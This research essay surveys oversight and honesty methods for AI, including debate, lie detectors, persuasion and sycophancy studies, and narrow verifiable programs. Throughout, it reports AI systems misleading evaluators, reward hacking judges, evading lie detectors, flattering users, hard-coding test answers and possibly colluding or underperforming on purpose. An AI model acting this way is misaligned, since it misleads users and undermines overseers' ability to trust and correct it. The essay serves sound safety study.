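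### How much the theorems prove

The second theorem is valuable because it shows that better labels alone, even faultless ones, cannot guarantee honesty as long as there are questions the evaluator cannot judge. It gives no probability that training will go wrong, and it is close to the familiar point that many rules can fit the same examples.

The first theorem makes a stronger claim but needs stronger assumptions, including that the system earns the highest possible reward everywhere, which no real system does. If race conditions appeared in one training example in 10,000, answering honestly about them would lower the average reward by only 0.00006, which might be too small a difference for training to pick up. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues in which stronger models learned from a weaker model's labels.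 The stronger models avoided some of the weaker model's errors and copied others.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. This leaves out the possibility, which worried Christiano and colleagues, that the system's concepts do not match human ones.

The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward. The evaluator in the model reaches a verdict from its own evidence before comparing that verdict with the system's answer, so the system cannot persuade it. The evaluation simulator still arises in this model. A chemist who reads the oracle's ten pages before deciding can be persuaded, which gives the oracle another way to earn reward for a wrong answer.

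More hopefully, they also proved that if the evidence available to a system settles the answer and the system is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding truthful answers, though they would still need an evaluator who knows what is true.

### Persuasion without deceit

A system can mislead people in these ways without trying to deceive them. In the example with ratings of 3, 7 and 9, the oracle might have been unable to tell which drafts were wrong. Selecting the highest-rated draft was enough to favour the misleading ones.

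Suppose an oracle tells a hospital that a drug works, and it doesn't. The oracle's best estimate may have been that the drug would work, and training may have taught it to argue every conclusion forcefully. Its answer was then honest but wrong, and more persuasive than the evidence justified. An evaluation simulator might instead have represented internally that the drug fails and still answered "it works", because the chemist would mark that as right. This answer is dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but it need not be part of any plan. The oracle would be deliberately deceitful only if it gave the answer because the hospital's false belief served some further goal, such as keeping the oracle in use.

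These cases are equally bad for the patient, but they need different remedies. Better data could correct the oracle's mistaken estimate. A method for reading the oracle's internal state might expose the evaluation simulator or the deceiver, but if the oracle made an honest mistake, there would be no hidden knowledge to find. If the oracle is deceiving the hospital, its other answers may serve the same goal, so correcting this one would not be enough.

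### Training that the second theorem does not cover

The second theorem applies only when training does not favour one capable system over another. Developers could avoid its conclusion by using information from inside the system, or by finding another reason to favour an honest system over an evaluation simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered proposals for doing this, such as penalising complexity.

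Using a lie detector during training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that models can learn evasive wording and partial truths that the detector misses. It concludes that the method is safest with an accurate detector and strong pressure to stay close to an honest reference model.

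Researchers can also create situations in which they know more than an outside reviewer would. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training an honest persona within a model. Researchers give the model either a biased or an unbiased instruction, and the AI that writes the training data is shown which instruction led to each response. A reviewer who saw only the response wouldn't know this, so imitating such a reviewer is no longer the easiest way to match the data. This is like the case of the vault operator who knows which flaw in the camera they exploited. The method has a similar limit, because researchers can supply such labels only for secrets they know themselves.

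Harris and colleagues tried telling models how reliable their evaluators were. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Each training example stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level absent from the training examples.

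The model then accepted 22 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The 22 per cent figure is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three left the model as sycophantic as before.

A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 65 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 50 per cent after training without labels. The original model, before training on the articles, scored 82 per cent on the same request, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

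Harris and colleagues' method keeps the evaluation simulator but has it imitate a better evaluator than any in its training data, and relies on the model to work out what that evaluator would say. For one-digit sums, the model can probably already produce the right answers. But for a question that no human evaluator can answer, nobody could tell whether the model had imitated a perfect evaluator or just a more confident one.

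## Experiments on persuasive wrong answers and on opposing arguments

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained two small language models, one to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and the other to write Python programs.

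Human ratings are expensive, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes to supply the reward during training. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly try a few simple cases.

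Real people then judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions of each kind. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers from after training, including many more of the wrong ones, although the share of correct answers had barely changed.

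| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's code was hard to follow, so they had to rely on those tests, and its faulty programs often passed them all. The reading model invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative.

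Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The training software cut each story off after about 482 tokens (word fragments), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimate that the model could not have worked out the answers to 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

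They repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and a prompt to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can usually get more reward by being right, but better evidence about questions that neither the model nor the source of its reward can answer. On those questions, training can improve only the argument, and people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers as a result. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting faults that researchers planted in another model, but it did little better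 than chance on the trained models, perhaps because they had no hidden right answer to find.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Training on feedback increased the share of replies with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On one benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

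### Persuasion by sheer quantity

Researchers have run much larger experiments on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Software and professional fact-checkers also assessed 466,769 of the models' claims.

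One method resembled the oracle that returns its highest-rated draft. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But it also made some models less accurate. With this strategy, 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other strategies. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

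The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but once the researchers accounted for the total number of checkable claims, the number of false ones made no clear difference.

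*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by comparing AI with skilled people. These included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

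The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it.

People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuaders had disappeared.

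These experiments measured agreement with political positions, which are mostly neither true nor false, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. The results on false claims matter more for oracles, because a chemist who reads ten pages full of claims about a drug may come away convinced and feel much the same whether the claims are true or false.

### Flattery

A system can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asks. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In one case described by the news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most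 popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

In the 2025 preprint of this work, Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set either to flatter them or not to. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Even so, they rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more.

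Users gave higher ratings to the version of the chatbot that discouraged them from reconsidering. The experiment cannot show that they ended up with false beliefs, because who was right in a quarrel is a matter of judgement and the chatbots had only one side of the story.

### When an explanation helps

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites experiments in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, and others in which it persuaded people to adopt them. Since AI can do both, its success in persuading someone is no evidence that the new belief is true. Explanations help people judge answers only if they are more persuasive for right answers than for wrong ones.

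Two studies reached different results on whether explanations help people judge an AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the American law-school admission test, together with an AI's answers. People were right 72.5 per cent of the time when the AI explained its answer, and 48.5 per cent when they saw only the answer. With explanations, they agreed with more of the AI's right answers (89.2 against 62.5 per cent) and recovered from more of its mistakes (47.5 against 27.5 per cent). In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, seeing a model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards made people more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

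The most likely reason for the difference is that the second study gave people no way to verify the solution. A question on the law-school test usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the text and find a bad step.

### How debate is supposed to work

One remedy is to let the evaluator hear opposing arguments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a zero-sum game in which two equally capable AIs defend different answers and an evaluator, called the judge, picks the winner.

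Suppose a hospital asks whether a new drug is safe for the liver. The first debater says it is, because none of the patients who completed a trial had liver damage. The second replies that 12 patients left the trial early and nine of them had abnormal liver tests, listed on page 212 of the trial report. The first answers that the abnormalities were mild. The second points to a patient whose result was ten times the normal limit, and the chemist finds that result on page 212.

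If there had been no opponent, the chemist would have had to notice the missing patients without help. The second debater had a reason to look for them, since finding them won the debate. If the first debater expects its opponent to look for such flaws, it does better to give an answer that will withstand criticism. This argument assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

In principle, a judge can settle a large dispute by checking only a small part of it. Suppose one debater states the total of a million expenses and the other says that the total is wrong. The first must then state a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these is wrong too, and the second debater says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds a single expense remains for the judge to look up.

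*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this saving mathematically. It measures the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict, and finds that this number can be very small even for complex questions. The result applies to ideal debaters, who always know which half to challenge.

### Debate with human judges

Early experiments on debate between AIs gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Some of the benefit came from the debaters quoting the hidden text, and the benefit shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when they tested debate on mathematics,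 programming and logic without hiding anything from the judge.

Both teams compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. Researchers often assign that answer, so it may be wrong. The judge is then much like someone who reads an oracle's ten pages without hearing an opposing argument.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 507 people, using ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. Each AI debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

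Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because its judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the arguments had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. Another group went from 52 to 63 per cent after reading a debate, which suggests that debate did more than confuse people, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

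Judges whose confidence in their verdicts was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people, giving more weight to confident ones. The accuracy of these combined verdicts rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, where people hear only one side. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose more after consultancy (20 per cent) than after debate (9.9 per cent).

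Rhetoric can still sway a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to fix the reader's attention on an early claim. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The four methods had similar estimated effects, though there were too few judges to confirm the effect of any one method.

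This experiment favored rhetoric in two ways. Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches as they were, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. An opponent able to reply might undo some of the 8.6 points. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and trained debaters might find tricks that work better than the four the researchers chose.

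### Debate with AI judges

People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so developers often use a weaker AI instead. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either. When copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they abandoned right answers at least as readily as wrong ones.

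Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge with a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

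In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a critic that notices no more than the judge has little to add.

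A judge also has to withstand training, when the debaters learn what persuades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model, the judge, would accept. In the debate version, they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were in favour, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

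Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. The longer-lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

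The benefit depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Since most of the solutions were correct, it must have persuaded the judge to reject many correct ones. The limit stopped this, but it also prevents a critic from describing any real flaw that takes more than 150 words to explain.

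### Flaws that nobody can find

The dispute over expenses worked because the second debater could tell which half of the list was wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw, a dishonest one can win. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false. The opponent can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. If the opponent must name the false statement, they can only guess, and will be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

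The judge can't side with an opponent just for saying that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any sound argument with many steps. An oracle's case for a drug might likewise contain thousands of plausible statements about chemistry, including one false statement that neither debater can find.

In prover-estimator debate, the first debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, no longer has to name a false one and instead gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and they argue about that one in the same way.

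In the example, the estimator can say that each range has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. The chances of a factor across the 1,000 ranges then add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which fits the estimator's view that there is exactly one. To win, the prover would have to show that some estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. For any range it is likely to pick, the estimate is off by only one part in 1,000. If the prover divides that range into another 1,000 parts, the error in each falls to about one in a million. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from the estimator.

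This protection can also work against an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime and an honest prover offers the same 1,000 statements. The estimator can again give each of them 99.9 per cent. Every estimate is nearly right, but together they imply that the number isn't prime, and the prover can't refute them one at a time. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore depends on an assumption called stability, which is roughly that a true answer has some supporting argument whose conclusion would not change if the probabilities of its steps were slightly off.

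The honest prover can show that a number is prime, because mathematicians know short proofs of primality that a computer can check quickly. It is much less clear that every true statement about a drug's safety has a stable argument, or that an AI could find it. The guarantee also applies to ideal debaters, which play the best strategy, and training might not produce such debaters.

### From small gaps in ability to large ones

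The judges in all these experiments were weaker than the debaters in some way, but the size of the gap varied. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the mathematics problems itself, and the trained solver about 75 per cent. In one of Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the debater solved 62.5 per cent of the visual puzzles and the judge only 12.5 per cent, so debate can help a judge that would rarely find the answer alone.

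The puzzles, however, are hard to solve but much easier to check. A critic can point to an example that a proposed solution gets wrong, and the judge can check it. A wide gap in problem-solving ability between debaters and judge does little harm if the judge can still confirm the decisive fact. Nobody has tested debate where the debaters understand a subject so much better than the judge that the judge can't understand the decisive fact. Adding a second superhuman debater would give the chemist another set of claims to take on trust.

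The available evidence suggests that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared four games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the supervised AI became stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that a solver learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, although an extra round of debate made up for this at the sizes they tried.

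If debate had failed with small gaps, there would be little reason to expect it to work with large ones. Its successes are harder to extrapolate, because the researchers needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy. If the question is whether a drug will still be safe in twenty years, there may be no fact a critic can cite that the chemist could look up.

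## Asking for a narrow program instead of an answer

If a chemist cannot judge an oracle's answer about a drug, one option is to ask the oracle for something the chemist can judge. Tor Okland Barstad proposed this in a series of LessWrong posts. The first, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), starts from the premise that a good response is much harder to fake for some requests than for others. For example, a proof of a mathematical conjecture is hard to fake because software can check each step. It is easier to fake good advice about which research a hospital should fund, because convincing but bad advice may look the same as good advice on the day it arrives.

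Barstad imagines a superintelligent AI that may only be pretending to help and that cannot escape from its computer. If people asked it for the source code of a safe successor, its answer would look excellent whether or not the code was safe. He proposes asking it for narrow programs instead, inspecting and testing them, and using them to get the answers people want. Programs that passed could then help people check more ambitious ones. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher Barstad cites, had compared a similar plan to the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the arch can support itself.

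### Finding an answer and checking one

In the debate over the 600-digit number, neither side could find the factors, but if someone supplied them, a laptop could multiply them and confirm the result almost instantly. Bostrom suggested that safety research could also use questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. People could show an oracle a supposedly safe AI design and ask it to explain any serious flaw in twenty words or fewer. If the explanation makes sense and they confirm the flaw, they don't need to trust the oracle, but if it reports no flaw, they have nothing to check.

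People disagree about how often checking work is easier than producing it. Christiano, in a passage Barstad quotes, wrote that in research and development checking is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. He was answering Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Barstad agrees with Christiano. But most of the experience behind Christiano's claim comes from people checking the work of other people, who knew about as much as they did and were rarely trying to fool them.

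Some questions have no easy check at all. Aaronson's *The NP genie*, a blog post about a genie for problems whose solutions are quick to verify, uses the Ark of the Covenant as one of its examples. A reader asked how people could tell it was the real Ark, even if the genie led them to it. Drugs can be partly checked early. A trial can show within months whether a compound shrinks tumours, but it takes twenty years to confirm that the compound is safe for that long.

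### A chess move and a chess program

Barstad's main example is a chess player who wants help from the AI. The player could ask for a good move and an explanation. Anyone can check that the move is legal, but a player much weaker than the AI can't tell whether it is the best one. If the AI had some reason to spoil this game, it could suggest a subtly bad move and give a convincing argument for it.

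The player could instead ask for a program that takes any chess position and returns a move. Before relying on it, the player could test it in games against existing chess programs of known strength, where the results don't depend on how well anyone argues. Barstad suggests checking whether it beats those programs while using less computation.

Barstad calls this kind of program a Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program, or STV. "Specialized" means it handles a limited range of tasks, perhaps only one, with input in a fixed format. If it has to reason, the reasoning should cover only that task and stay closed off from the rest of the program. "Transparent" means it is no harder to understand than it has to be. The code should be split into modules, with diagrams and plain descriptions. "Verifiable" means people can confirm what the program does by formal proof, by testing its parts or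 by comparing its output with real data.

All of these are matters of degree, and they can conflict with performance. The strongest chess programs now judge positions with a neural network, which nobody can read like ordinary code. A player who insisted on fully readable code would probably get a weaker program. Barstad would allow such a network if the code around it limits what it can do. For example, the network might only score positions, while ordinary code lists the legal moves and picks the one that leads to the highest score. At worst, the network could then cause a bad move.

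Barstad would also accept some programs that people only partly trust. For example, people who are 90 per cent confident in a program might use it as an extra check in a larger system, where it could help but do little damage.

### Why a program might be harder to fake

A chess program has to play well in every position, while a suggested move has to look good in only one. To spoil a particular game, an AI would have to give the program a flaw that also affected other games, or make it recognise that game. A flaw affecting one position in 500 would come up about eight times in 100 games of 40 moves. Testers who looked only at who won could still miss it, because a single weak move often doesn't decide a game. They would do better to compare individual moves with the choices of other strong programs.

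Testers can also try the program on cases whose results they already know. Barstad stresses that the AI should not have had access to these results, since it could otherwise store them in the program, as Codex did when it put a table of answers in its fake compiler. But success on known cases is good evidence only about similar cases. A program that correctly predicts the side effects of 200 old drugs may fail on a compound unlike any of them.

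Anyone who opened the file could also easily recognise the table in Codex's compiler as cheating. Barstad makes the same point with the example of a calculator that has separate circuitry for adding 237 and 418, which would rightly make people suspicious because addition doesn't need it. Outside arithmetic, many exceptions are legitimate. A program that calculates drug doses needs special rules for children and for people with kidney disease, and a reader who doesn't know which rules belong there could miss a harmful one.

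Rewarding short programs would penalize needless exceptions. Barstad imagines a programmer who is writing a program to calculate the area of a square and knows that the tests will use only sides between 3.2 and 4.77. The programmer wants the program to return 43 for a square with sides of 10. That exception takes extra code, so an honest rival would win with a shorter program. Barstad acknowledges that rewarding shortness can backfire. If the tests used only sides of 0 and 1, a program that returned the length of the side would pass, and it would be shorter than one that multiplied.

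Barstad would also have several AIs write the program in different ways, then run the versions side by side. He would ask one copy of an AI for the answer, another for a program that finds it, and another for a program that writes such programs, without telling any of them about the other requests. If the results differ, something may be wrong. Like Bostrom's comparison of several oracles, this works best when there is only one right result. Two good chess programs often choose different moves, so it would be more useful to compare whether they classify a position as a forced win.

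Several AIs might still agree on a false answer, by accident or on purpose. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that developers could easily prevent deliberate collusion. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Developers can use many systems with different training and information, give them no memory of earlier questions, and include critics tasked with exposing false answers, so that a single critic could foil the collusion.

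Someone might object that superintelligent systems would cooperate without communicating, because each would work out that others like it exist. Drexler replied that they would also work out that systems unlike them exist, including the critics, and would see that deception was too risky. This is a good reply to worries about a conspiracy, but systems that learned from the same books can still easily make the same mistake by accident.

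Asking for a program also gives the AI less information about what people want to know. An AI asked for a chess move needs to know the position, and might guess which match it comes from. An AI asked for a chess program learns neither, and one asked for a program that writes game-playing programs may not even learn that the game is chess. This makes it harder for the AI to mislead people about a particular matter. It helps less against code in the program that waits for an opportunity, because the finished program receives every position the player enters.

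Finally, Barstad argues that unclear code would be a warning sign, because people who know that the AI is superintelligent can expect it to write much clearer code than a human programmer could. But they may not know how clear the code could have been. When a reader questioned whether a superintelligence's work would always look helpful, Barstad agreed that it might pretend to be less capable than it was. He thought it would have reason not to do this enough for people to notice, but it could still do it a little.

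### A physics simulator

Barstad also suggests asking for a physics simulator. Suppose engineers want to know how a new valve will behave under high pressure. They could ask the AI for a program that simulates valves, compare its predictions with measurements of existing valves, and then use it on the new design. The simulator's code should be much easier to inspect than the AI that wrote it.

In Barstad's version, the engineers could leave some of the starting conditions unspecified, and the simulator would describe the range of possible outcomes. He would also like the same code to cover many physical systems, so that people could test it on all of them. Code for simulating a brain, for example, might also have to simulate a gut or a flower correctly.

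Testers can detect errors in a simulator more easily if they require it to predict more than a final result. In one of Barstad's toy examples, a program predicts where a moving ball will end up. If it must also predict the ball's position in each frame of a video, a wrong account of the motion has many more chances to conflict with the recording. Barstad compares this to questioning a witness, since a liar who has to answer more questions is more likely to slip up.

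A hospital could ask for a simulator of how the liver processes drugs. The simulator might predict hourly drug levels in the blood and weekly liver-test results, and the chemist could compare these with records from old trials that the AI had not seen. A good match would be much better evidence than ten pages of argument. It wouldn't establish that a new drug is safe for twenty years, because few trials last that long. The simulation also wouldn't show harm caused by a process the simulator left out.

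### Predicting how people would judge an argument

Many questions have no past results to test a program against. For these, Barstad proposed a more elaborate scheme in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*. An AI would break its argument into a network of small pieces. Each piece would be an assumption or one step of reasoning, such as "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal". People could judge a piece without knowing what the whole argument was meant to prove.

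Barstad expected that reviewing even a small step might take 30 to 60 minutes, because reviewers would have to learn the terms and check that they had understood them. They would therefore review a small fraction of the pieces, or none, and narrow programs would predict what the reviewers would have said about the rest.

Barstad thought programs that predict people were likely to be possible, but said it was also plausible that they weren't. Simple cases are easy. For example, a calculator can predict what answer a careful person will give when multiplying two small numbers. At the other extreme, Barstad considered simulating human brains, and warned that this might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Drexler had suggested a similar but less drastic approach, training models on news, history, fiction and law so that they could predict what people would approve of.

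A scoring rule would then combine the predicted verdicts into a score for the whole argument. It might give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. It should also take account of length, because each step adds another chance of a mistake. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9 per cent likely to be right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is only about 37 per cent. A conclusion supported by several separate lines of reasoning could score higher, since it might still hold if one of them contained a mistake.

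To test the scoring rule, AIs would try to build high-scoring arguments both for a claim and against it. If they could do both, the rule would have what Barstad calls "wiggle room", and people should not trust it. Some rules in arithmetic have no wiggle room. For example, a rule could require an AI to show that a number isn't prime by giving two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. The AI can give 7 and 13 for 91, but even a superintelligence can't find such a pair for 97, which is prime.

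Barstad hoped that rules for other arguments could come close to this. He compared them to restrictions on a magician, who would find it much harder to fool an audience without cards and with every movement filmed in slow motion. The main purpose of arguing both sides here, unlike in a debate, is to test the scoring rule.

The scheme deliberately uses something like the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues. Barstad would build a program to predict what people would believe, then use it to find out when arguments can mislead them.

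A scoring rule with no wiggle room can still be bad. In *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, Barstad noted that any rule that reliably picks out good human judgements will have little wiggle room, but that a rule can also have little wiggle room for other reasons. For example, it could give high scores only to arguments for the conclusion its designer favours. To prevent this, Barstad would restrict the kinds of rules AIs could propose and hide the network's topic from the code that scores it. He would also check whether different permitted rules supported the same conclusions.

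These precautions don't help if all the reviewers share a mistake. Before 1905, almost every physicist would have agreed that if two events happen at the same time for one observer, they happen at the same time for everyone. An argument for this claim might have scored well and an argument against it badly. The scoring rule would then have passed the test while supporting a false conclusion.

The test also fails if the AIs don't try hard enough. An AI that could argue convincingly for both sides might hide this by arguing poorly for one of them. Barstad's scheme assumes that the AIs try to get the highest possible score on every request. He raises the question of how to ensure this, but jokingly leaves it as an exercise for the reader.

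### Drexler's services

Barstad lists Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" among the work that influenced or parallels his own. Drexler argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited task, rather than one system with goals of its own. Some services would develop new ones when people needed them, so no single service would have to be able to do everything.

Drexler's main example was translation. A good translator may need to know about chemistry, history and human motives, but its task is only to turn one text into another. He argued that training a system to do this well and efficiently would direct all its knowledge towards translating, so a system could have wide knowledge without having wide-ranging goals.

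For systems that give advice, he proposed changing what developers reward. Suppose treatment A would cure 60 out of 100 patients, and a doctor would follow a recommendation to use it 90 per cent of the time. Treatment B would cure 80, but the doctor would follow that recommendation only half the time. An adviser rewarded for the number of patients cured can expect 54 cures if it recommends A and 40 if it recommends B. It could raise that to 80 by manipulating the doctor into always accepting B.

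Drexler would instead reward the adviser for how well its recommendation would work if the doctor followed it. The adviser should then recommend B and would gain nothing by manipulating the doctor, but somebody still has to estimate the cure rates correctly. Drexler also warned that competition between companies may favour advisers that people find appealing over those that give good advice.

He expected services to provide the benefits of general AI agents, leaving little reason to build the agents. Developers have not followed this path closely. The leading AI products of 2026 use general models that can translate, write programs and act as agents. Barstad's plan fits this situation better in one respect, since it starts with a single system that has broad abilities and describes how people could get narrow programs from it.

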